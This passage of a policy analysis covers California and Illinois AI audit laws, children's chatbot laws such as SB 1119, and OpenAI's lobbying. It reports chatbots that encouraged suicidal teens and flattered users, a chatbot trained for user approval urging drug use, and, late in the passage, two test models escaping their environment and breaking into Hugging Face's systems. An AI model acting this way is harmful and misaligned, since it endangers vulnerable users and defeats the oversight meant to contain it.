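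There is an argument for the looser rule. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and most jobs that use the skill are at the companies under audit. A year-long ban after every audit might discourage these people from becoming auditors. California also generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from changing jobs, and the 2025 text had to override that policy expressly. Legislators could have kept the ban for lead auditors only, which would have protected the most important judgments while restricting fewer people.

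Dropping the ban on knowing misstatements is harder to explain, because no honest auditor needs to make them. The duty to use impartial judgment probably covers the worst cases, and fraud remains unlawful. The lack of a confidentiality rule is also surprising, since the trade groups had asked for one. Without it, clients will have to protect their secrets by contract.

### Who is liable when an audit is wrong

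The company under audit remains responsible for its own conduct. If it violates its safety framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty even if an auditor reported that it had complied. A favourable report could still help the company defend itself against a charge of making false statements, because SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

AB 1405 sets no fine for the auditor and creates no private right to sue. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry, after written notice and a chance to correct the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. The attorney general would have to rely on other laws, such as the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice. The audit clause that Wiener removed from SB 53 would have allowed penalties of up to $10,000.

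Enforcement against unregistered auditors is weaker still. The agency's powers under AB 1405, including removal from the registry, apply only to violations by registered auditors. The law bans unregistered audits but sets no penalty for them, so enforcing the ban also depends on a lawsuit under other laws.

Ordinary contract and negligence law fills part of the gap, since a client can sue its auditor for breaking their agreement or doing careless work. But an overly favourable report seldom causes the client a loss it can recover unless the error later costs it money, and the contract may cap the auditor's liability.

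Outsiders have a harder time suing an auditor. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992), investors sued the auditor of a failed computer company, and the California Supreme Court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Outsiders can still sue over careless misstatements if the auditor specifically intended to influence them, and over fraud if they could be expected to rely on the report.

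Suppose an auditor in the self-driving case had carelessly approved the developer's safety controls. The developer could sue the auditor for some of what it had to pay the pedestrian's family. The fleet company might have a claim if the auditor had written the report to persuade buyers like it. The family would struggle to recover anything from the auditor, because the pedestrian never read or relied on the report.

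*Bily* concerned lost money, however, and courts are more willing to protect people from physical harm. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of the magazine that had endorsed them, allegedly without proper testing. She had bought the shoes in reliance on the endorsement. California courts also recognise a claim against someone who takes on safety work for another and does it carelessly, if this increases the danger to third parties. The family could try that argument against the auditor, but courts might not apply it to a check of paperwork and internal controls.

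The trade groups therefore got only some of the legal consequences they demanded. An auditor can lose its registration and reputation, and its client can sue, but the people a bad audit is most likely to endanger have the weakest claims against the auditor.

### Illinois audits begin a year before the registry

Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor starting January 1, 2028, which is also California's deadline for its IVO criteria. California's ban on unregistered auditors begins a year later. Unless the agency designates IVOs very quickly, developers will choose their first Illinois auditors without a state list. IVO status could later help an auditor show the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires, but Illinois does not have to accept it.

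It is uncertain whether the California rules will apply to Illinois audits even in 2029. "State law" in a California statute probably means California law, and AB 1405 does not affect audits required by statutes that took effect before it. But because the two states' frontier laws overlap so much, an auditor who checks a company's framework for Illinois will normally also be checking controls that California requires, so a cautious audit firm would register.

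California requires an auditor to keep the documents that support its conclusions for ten years, while Illinois lets a developer keep its documents on its own premises and restrict copying. Before signing a contract to do one audit for both states, an auditor would therefore need the developer's permission to take away enough evidence to meet California's rule.

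## 2025 to 2026: state rules for minors who use chatbots

California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, requires large companies whose chatbots minors use to hire an outside auditor every two years, and it limits how those chatbots may treat children. The state's rules for auditors, signed a day earlier, do not require any company to hire one. SB 1119 followed a narrower law, a veto and a ballot measure that OpenAI helped to write.

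### The evidence that moved legislators

SB 1119 is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from asking his family for help and advised him on methods. In an earlier lawsuit, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, blamed his death on Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters. Sewell had formed a romantic attachment to one of them. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes messages in which the character stayed in its romantic role after he wrote about suicide.

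Chat records are strong evidence of what the chatbots produced. But plaintiffs choose which messages to quote, and the messages alone cannot establish that a teenager would have survived if they had not used the chatbot. No jury decided that question in the Setzer case, because the parties settled.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists eight cases since 2023 in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence by teenagers and young adults, though such a list cannot show how common these cases are. The committee also cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure covers all ages, and many of those people would have been ill anyway.

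Surveys show that many teenagers use companion chatbots. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that rates media and technology for families, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. Nearly three-quarters had tried an AI companion, and more than half used one regularly (which could mean only a few times a month). About a third of users reported negative experiences, such as discomfort with a chatbot's behavior. A February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general gave lower figures: about half of teenagers had used a companion chatbot, 24 percent at least weekly and 11 percent daily. Different definitions of "companion" and "regular" probably explain much of the gap. Neither survey measured whether the chatbots harmed anyone's health.

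Advocates sometimes overstated such numbers. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy told legislators that 20 percent of students had been in a romantic relationship with AI. The figure probably comes from a Center for Democracy & Technology survey, in which about one in five high school students said that they or someone they knew had been in one.

Experiments give better evidence about cause and effect. In a March 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. On average, AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people's answers. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and more convinced that they were right. Participants also trusted such models more, which gives companies a commercial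 reason to tolerate the problem. The experiments covered everyday disputes and did not test teenagers in a crisis.

In another experiment that legislators cited, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to win approval from simulated users, and it urged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine. The experiment does not show how often commercial products behave this way.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. They described parents' reports of chatbots that pursued sexual role-play with children or told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and hide it. They asked the companies to accept independent audits that regulators could review. Several companies had already taken voluntary steps. Character.AI had announced a ban on users under 18, and OpenAI had promised parents linked accounts and alerts.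 But companies can withdraw voluntary measures at any time, and outsiders have little way to check how well they work.

This evidence is enough to justify rules against specific behavior by chatbots, such as encouraging self-harm, because the chat records show that it happens and nobody defends it. The evidence is much less useful for deciding how many hours a day a teenager can safely use a chatbot.

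### SB 243: disclosure and a suicide protocol

California's first chatbot law, SB 243 by Senator Steve Padilla, became law on October 13, 2025. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what the product can do, it can include a general assistant such as ChatGPT. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or internal research, video game bots limited to the game, and simple voice-activated speakers.

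The law gives operators, the companies that offer these chatbots, the following duties:

- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI.
- The operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.
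- The operator must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- From July 2027 the operator must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The duties towards minors apply only when the operator "knows" a user's age, so a company could avoid them by not asking. The yearly report also became less useful as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 243*, would have made companies count how often users showed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. The final law requires a count only of referrals to crisis services, so a company whose chatbot misses every warning sign would report zero, as would one whose users are never in danger.

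Legislators also removed the bill's audit clause. In July 2025 the bill still required regular third-party audits with a published summary, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. TechNet later said legislators removed the clause after companies explained the costs and the risk of exposing proprietary information.

### AB 1064: the veto and the governor's reasons

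On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that the original version would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots, social scoring and some facial recognition for children, and would have required developers to classify their systems by potential harm. A nine-member state board would have overseen the regulations, including the criteria for rating risk. The Senate had narrowed the bill to companion chatbots.

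The version that reached Newsom barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use, disordered eating or illegal activity; giving therapy without professional supervision; engaging in sexual interactions; putting agreement with the child ahead of facts or safety; or putting engagement ahead of the other safeguards.

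Newsom called the interactions that the bill targeted "abhorrent". But he thought its restrictions were so broad that they could lead to a total ban on chatbots for minors, and that minors need to learn how to use AI safely. He promised to work on a new bill the next year.

Opponents had made the same argument with the example of a chatbot that answers a question about healthy eating. The answer could encourage an eating disorder in a user who has one, and the company would be liable even if the user had never mentioned it. The example is fair, because language models' answers vary and no developer can rule out a bad one. Under the bill, taking sensible precautions would not have protected the company. Supporters could reply that a company unable to meet the standard should not sell to children, but that would have deprived children of homework helpers as well as artificial girlfriends. *Big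 Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), published by the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blames the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. The lobbying did take place, but the bill also had the drafting problem that opponents described.

### The ballot measures

Common Sense Media turned to a ballot measure, and OpenAI filed a rival one. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). It would have barred manipulative designs that create emotional dependence or simulate romance with minors, and required companies to give parents tools to monitor and limit use. It would also have required independent audits, which companies had helped remove from SB 243 and OpenAI now supported. The attorney general would have enforced the act.

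Child safety and civil society groups opposed the measure in a March open letter titled *Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California*. Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure had numerous loopholes and limited the state's ability to enforce it. California legislators generally cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the law itself allows it, so a loophole might have lasted until another statewide vote. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign, and legislators used the measure's framework for two parallel bills.

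The Assembly passed AB 2023, by Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, in May 2026, but the Senate set it aside on August 30 at Padilla's request, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026). Legislators went ahead with Padilla's SB 1119, which the Senate gave final approval the next day, 39 to 0.

### SB 1119: whom it covers and how companies learn a user's age

SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff. A company that bars minors is exempt from most of the duties, but it must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so.

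Operators can either apply the child protections to everyone or find out who is a child. To find out, they rely mainly on the Digital Age Assurance Act, a 2025 California law. From 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age, and the operating system will pass apps one of four age brackets without identifying the child. If that does not establish the age, the operator must use the method in SB 976, a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds that requires companies to reasonably determine that a user is not a child.

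If a 15-year-old's phone reports the correct age bracket but her account is not linked to a parent's, the chatbot may not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications. It must limit her to one hour per session and two hours a day across the company's chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. If she were 16, the company could turn memory on by default if it had effective controls to stop long-term memory from weakening its safeguards.

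If a minor writes about suicide, the chatbot must refer her to a crisis service. If the company decides that she is in credible and imminent danger, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to hers or give her a direct connection to a crisis helpline. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* describes a duty to notify parents of emotional distress, but the helpline satisfies the law even when a parent's account is linked. The company must try to notify a parent once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would give a family like the Raines better evidence.

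TechNet objected that the same time limits would apply to a companion app and to a 17-year-old's homework assistant. The criticism is reasonable, since nothing in the evidence before the legislature supports setting the limit at one hour or two. Parents who link their accounts can change the limits, but teenagers whose parents are absent or uninterested have no way around them.

### Behavior that companies must prevent

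The law lists 14 kinds of chatbot behavior towards children. They include:

- encouraging self-harm, drug use, disordered eating or harm to others
- sexual content and simulated romantic interest
- attempts to diagnose or treat the child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device
- discouraging the child from taking breaks or from sharing health or safety concerns with a suitable adult
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
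- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- encouraging the child to hide their use or get around parental controls

SB 1119 requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent this behavior. AB 1064 covered much of the same conduct, but the main difference is that it would have barred minors from any chatbot foreseeably capable of it. Under SB 1119, a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly and fixed the problems it found has a defense if the chatbot still gives a bad answer.

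Some items remain hard to apply. A company must try to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, but the law does not explain when comforting a teenager after a breakup becomes encouragement. The law also replaces the July draft's ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses with one on praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". The new wording no longer depends on whether the company meant to increase engagement, which would have been hard to prove, but people will still disagree about how much praise is too much.

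SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap in California's rules for minors. It deletes SB 243's specific duties towards known minors on January 1, 2027, apparently because TechNet complained that the two sets of rules overlapped, but its replacement rules don't start until July 1. Until then, California will have no chatbot-specific rule requiring break reminders for minors or measures against sexually explicit images, though the general suicide protocol stays in force.

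### The audits became weaker before the bill passed

The audit rules changed a great deal between the July committee hearing and the final vote, and some commentary still describes the earlier version. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026), for example, refers to yearly risk assessments, which the final law does not require.

| Subject | Committee version, July 2026 | Law as signed |
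|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year, starting 180 days after the attorney general adopts rules | First by January 1, 2029, then every two years |
| Rules for auditors | Written by the attorney general | Left to AB 1405 |
| Full audit report | Goes to the attorney general, who may share it with researchers and other agencies | Goes to the attorney general only on request, "for cause" |
| Public information about audits | Yearly report by the attorney general | High-level summary by the company |
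| Smaller companies | Included | Exempt until 2032 if revenue is under $500 million |
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a launch or substantial change |
| Simulated romantic interest | No specific rule | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent it |

Cost probably played a part. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) had projected significant one-time costs for writing the auditor rules and major yearly costs for the public report. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the audits burdensome and ineffective, and argued that the legislature, not the attorney general, should define the audits' role. Even Oakland Privacy, which wanted a stronger bill, suggested audits every two years.

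Legislators wrote two versions of the audit section. The longer one requires auditors to be independent and competent, and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, but it applies only if AB 1405 does not become law. Newsom signed AB 1405, so the shorter version applies. It has none of those rules and relies on AB 1405 to supply them. But AB 1405's registration rules begin on January 1, 2029, the deadline for the first child safety audits. A company that finishes its audit in 2028 may therefore need only an "independent third-party auditor", a term the law does not define.

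The exemption for smaller companies is a more serious weakness. It probably covers most businesses that specialise in AI companions, because they earn far less than OpenAI or Google. A small service that still admits minors would have to follow the safety rules from 2027 but would not need an outside audit until 2032.

For the companies it covers, the audit under SB 1119 should mean more than the one in Illinois. A frontier developer writes the framework that its Illinois auditor checks, so the developer can promise very little. SB 1119 sets minimum standards itself, and the auditor must report any material deviation from them, such as notifications left on by default. The report must also describe how the company tested its safeguards. However, the auditor does not have to test the chatbot and might miss a problem that the company's tests missed.

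A company must also commission a new audit before releasing a substantial change that increases the risk to children. The company's own risk assessment determines whether the risk has increased, so the company has an incentive to find no increase.

Under SB 1119, parents will see less than the public will see in Illinois, where developers must publish a redacted copy of the whole report. The company writes the public summary and has 90 days to post it. The attorney general receives a more detailed summary within 30 business days, with a company officer's statement, not made under penalty of perjury, that it is accurate. The attorney general needs a reason to request the full report, and a summary written by the company may not provide one. Complaints might provide one through the public system for reporting chatbot incidents, which the attorney general must set up by January 2028.

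### Penalties and lawsuits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. These sums can grow much faster than the penalties in the frontier laws. If a company negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the Illinois audit law.

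A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue, but only for violations of the rules on crisis protocols, design safeguards, default settings, AI notices and prohibited behavior. Prohibited behavior includes some advertising during chats, such as ads targeted using what the child has told the chatbot. The act does not let families sue a company for skipping its audit or risk assessment, or for selling a child's data. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

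The final law no longer mentions punitive damages, which trade groups had opposed. It also lacks SB 243's minimum award of $1,000, so a family with small or unprovable losses has little reason to sue under it. Families can still bring ordinary claims for negligence or a defective product, as the Raines did.

### Other designs

New York attached a different set of rules, the Safe By Design Act, to its 2026 budget. Platforms must turn off minors' access to AI companions by default, according to IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line*, and children under 13 need parental consent to use covered platforms. None of the default protections requires age verification, so the state avoids collecting documents but depends more on children giving their real age. A default of no access is simpler to check than California's list of 14 behaviors, but it does little to protect a teenager once someone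 has turned the companion on.

New York's legislature also passed a chatbot bill, S. 9051, that builds on the language of AB 1064. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and the group Parent Collective urged California to copy it. Some supporters of SB 1119 wanted a clear ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship. California banned only part of that, so a chatbot may act as a teenager's friend as long as it does not simulate romance, claim a special bond or encourage the child to depend on it for support.

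A bill before the Utah Legislature would give the state a larger role. The Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity would write standards for checking age and for a safe harbor, which typically protects companies that follow approved practices. Operators would report to the office every year, and it could investigate them and decide whether they had broken the rules. The state would not have to rely on an auditor the company pays, but the office would need a budget and expert staff, and an economic development office might not be the most demanding regulator.

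California adopted SB 867, which bans companies for four years from making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16. A ban on these toys is easier to defend than a ban on general chatbots, which children can also use for schoolwork.

### Free speech

CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that some critics call California's new technology laws a "First Amendment nightmare". The closest ruling on chatbots came in the Setzer case in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defense and let the case continue as a product liability claim. The judge decided only that she was not ready, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, though news reports took the ruling to mean that the First Amendment does not protect chatbots. The case later settled, which prevented an appeal.

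Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argue that the First Amendment protects human expression, and that nobody decides in advance what a language model will write. They cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms select posts. Barrett suggested that when a company leaves decisions to an AI system, a human may no longer be making the expressive choice. But she wrote only for herself, and the majority affirmed that the First Amendment protects platforms' editorial decisions.

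Cass Sunstein, the Harvard law professor whom the staff quote, also points out a weakness in the argument. He argues that AI has no rights of its own but that restricting it might violate the rights of people, including those who want to read what it produces. Minors have such rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for children.

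The staff reply that the bill targets content that would probably be illegal if an adult said it to a child. That is true of sexual solicitation and may be true of urging suicide, but it is not true of flattery or of claiming to have feelings. Courts would probably uphold the disclosure rules and parental controls most easily. The rules on praise, emotional reliance and claims of consciousness are more vulnerable to legal challenge, because they depend on the content of a reply and some of them are vague. The law allows courts to strike down one part and keep the rest.

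The risk assessments could also face a legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a similar duty in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which made online services give opinions on whether their designs could expose children to harmful content. SB 1119 may be more likely to survive a challenge because it requires companies to assess the effects of their own product, not material that other people posted.

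### Children's privacy law and Section 230

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires verifiable parental consent before an online service knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13. COPPA overrides inconsistent state rules, but in *Jones v. Google* the federal appeals court that covers California held that states may enforce laws consistent with it. Most of SB 1119 protects teenagers whom COPPA does not cover, or regulates behavior unrelated to data. The bill also provides that no company has to violate federal law to comply.

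Federal and state law could still conflict over deletion. COPPA lets parents demand that a company delete a young child's information, but SB 1119 bars companies from deleting an account linked to preserved records of self-harm. The federal right would probably prevail in court for children under 13.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that others provide. It applies more clearly to a forum that hosts a stranger's post than to a company whose own model writes the reply. In a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the protection would not extend to AI-generated content. Companies have a better argument when users create the characters, as on Character.AI, because some of the harmful material may come from another person. SB 1119 is less exposed to this defense because it regulates the company's own safeguards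 and settings.

### Checking age without collecting more data

To follow a rule that protects only children, a company must know which users are children, and reliable ways to find out tend to be intrusive. Checking identity documents works well but creates records that thieves could steal. Estimating age from faces or conversations avoids the documents but requires analysing images or private messages, including those of adults.

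California's age brackets are a sensible compromise, because the chatbot company learns only the bracket, but they are easy to defeat. No one verifies what the parent enters, and a child who borrows an adult's tablet looks like an adult. When Newsom signed the package, he said that children in Australia were already getting around its age limits and that California was regulating the features instead. The claim about California is only partly true of chatbots, because a company that relies on age signals may leave those features on for a child it mistakes for an adult.

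The age brackets could also lead companies to exclude children under 13. A company that receives an "under 13" signal can no longer plausibly deny knowing the user's age, so COPPA's parental consent rules apply, and refusing the user is cheaper than obtaining consent. In its August letter supporting SB 1119, OpenAI (2026) described protections for users aged 13 to 17 and did not mention a product for younger children.

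Memory creates a similar conflict. The July version of SB 1119 would have required companies to delete children's conversations within 48 hours by default. That would have limited what a company could learn about a child, but it could also have destroyed evidence that a family or prosecutor needed after a death. The final law requires companies to turn off memory between conversations and restricts how they may use stored data, but it does not require quick deletion.

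A company can avoid checking ages by applying the child settings to everyone. But it may lift the two-hour daily limit only for users it actually knows to be adults, so most adults who want more time would have to prove their age.

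## 2024 to 2026: how AI companies changed their positions on state bills

In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's first attempt to require outside audits, but by 2026 it supported audit requirements in several states. Anthropic, which had been more favorable from the start, also became more supportive. Several industry trade groups were still opposing audits in the summer of 2026. The companies' reasons matter to legislators because a company that has come to fear what its models can do will probably keep supporting audits, while one that only wanted to avoid a tougher bill may stop once that bill fails.

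| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Asked the state to accept federal or EU commitments instead | Endorsed after its author removed the audits |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, April 2026) | Supported, then rejected its liability shield in May | Opposed |
| SB 315 (Illinois, May 2026) | Supported | Supported |
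| SB 1119 (California, August 2026) | Supported | Took part in the negotiations |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) | Endorsed on September 9 | Supported in August |

### OpenAI's opposition in 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. OpenAI's lobbyists were among those who urged Newsom to veto the bill, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*.

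OpenAI tried a different approach to SB 53. On August 11, 2025, while the bill still contained an audit clause, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), which asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

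OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code, and it had already agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test its models for national security risks. It could therefore have met California's requirements with commitments it had already made. But CAISI's tests evaluate risks and would not have replaced the compliance audit in SB 53. Legislators did not adopt the proposal.

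The same year, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI supported the goal of a strong national approach and would take direction from Congress on how to achieve it. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reads the post as a strong sign that the company favoured a moratorium on state AI laws.

OpenAI also lobbied against AB 1064, a bill on children's chatbots that Newsom vetoed in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. When Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure with similar provisions, OpenAI filed a competing one that mostly repeated the chatbot law Newsom had just signed. Under both measures, the one with more votes would prevail, so OpenAI's milder version could have cancelled the stricter one. CalMatters reported in *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect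 kids* (2026) that critics called the move manipulative. In the merged measure of January 2026, OpenAI accepted independent audits and Common Sense Media dropped its proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation.

### SB 3444: a shield against lawsuits over disasters

In spring 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of an Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), that would have protected developers from lawsuits over "critical harms" their models might cause. These were the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

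A developer would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million in computing costs, and had no revenue threshold.

Suppose a group uses a model to make a chemical weapon that injures 150 people, and the victims can show that the developer tested the model carelessly and missed an obvious danger. That evidence would help them win an ordinary negligence case. Under SB 3444, they would lose if the developer had published the two documents and followed its protocol, because carelessness falls short of recklessness, which usually means knowingly disregarding a serious risk. The shield would not apply if the weapon had injured only 80 people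 and done less than $1 billion in damage, so the developer would have more protection from liability for the worse disaster.

Qualifying for this protection would have been easy. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of seven subjects, including an "illustrative summary" of what the company might do if a model reached a danger threshold. The company could redact the protocol, and no outsider would have checked it. A developer could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. Under the bill's text, a company that published nothing would simply have gone without the protection, although *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes the safety plan as a requirement without enforcement. The early version of California's SB 813 offered a similar defense, but only to companies whose product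 an outside certifier had approved.

Two other clauses matched what OpenAI had wanted from California. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by accepting the EU's requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency, much as Lehane had proposed in 2025. The act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

There is a case for limiting liability, because damages from a catastrophe could bankrupt almost any developer, and fear of them might keep useful models off the market. OpenAI's spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). But the bill would have protected companies without any evidence that their precautions worked. Gabriel Weil,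 a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable for the harm whatever their state of mind.

OpenAI retreated within weeks. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), a post on the Illinois news site Capitol Fax, reproduces a report on the company's written testimony to the state Senate in the week of May 11. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had testified for SB 3444, wrote that OpenAI did not support the bill's safe harbor. She said the company had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on liability as an endorsement.

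This explanation is hard to accept because the liability shield was the bill's main provision, and the publishing rules were only conditions for getting it. The company's spokesperson had also praised the bill's approach in April without expressing any reservation about liability. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, the Senate returned SB 3444 to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the day after passing SB 315. The bill went no further that spring.

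### "Reverse federalism"

In the same testimony OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which requires the yearly audits that California and New York had dropped. Lehane told Politico that the endorsement was part of a plan he called "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would encourage large states to pass matching laws until they amounted to a national standard.

Lehane modelled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass a federal one. Privacy advocates saw those laws as gifts to the industry, mainly because they did not let people sue over violations. Lehane said OpenAI wanted relatively strong safety rules, partly because they could help reverse growing public opposition to AI. He also credited governors with much of the company's success in shaping the California and New York laws. A spokesperson for California's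 governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that no single stakeholder engineers the governor's decisions.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) proposed in July that the matching laws require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond these elements and argued that states should leave significant national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Under his plan, independent auditors could therefore check whether a company keeps its promises, but state agencies would not test its models.

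In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, since California's reporting rules did not cover it. On August 21 the company also asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law. The definition of the conduct to be monitored is narrow and closely fits the July break-in, but the change would fill a gap in the law.

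On September 9 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills: SB 813 and AB 1405 on auditors, SB 1119 on children's chatbots, and AB 1864, which would make companies that synthesise DNA follow federal screening standards. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. He also said that OpenAI supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. The California endorsements came too late to affect the legislature's votes, since it had already passed all four bills, and Newsom signed the two on auditors the same day.

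Lehane's list of laws that OpenAI "has supported" includes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken both. Calvin is not a neutral source, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53, but the August 2025 letter supports his account of that bill.

### OpenAI and SB 1119

OpenAI had more influence over SB 1119 because it joined the negotiations before the legislature voted. Ann O'Leary, its vice president for global policy, worked with the bill's authors. A participant told Forlini that the talks were occasionally heated. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

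Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought out Newsom over the bill in the last week of August, as the session was ending. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week. On Friday, August 28, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Nobody has established whether Altman influenced the change.

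OpenAI's letter of support, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), has the same date as those amendments. In it, O'Leary praised the bill's audits, age checks and crisis support. She also welcomed legislators' effort to preserve "responsible uses of memory" between conversations, and stressed that AI is not social media. Ten days earlier, the company had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies many of the protections the bill requires. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) presented the product as an example of the bill's approach.

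### Anthropic

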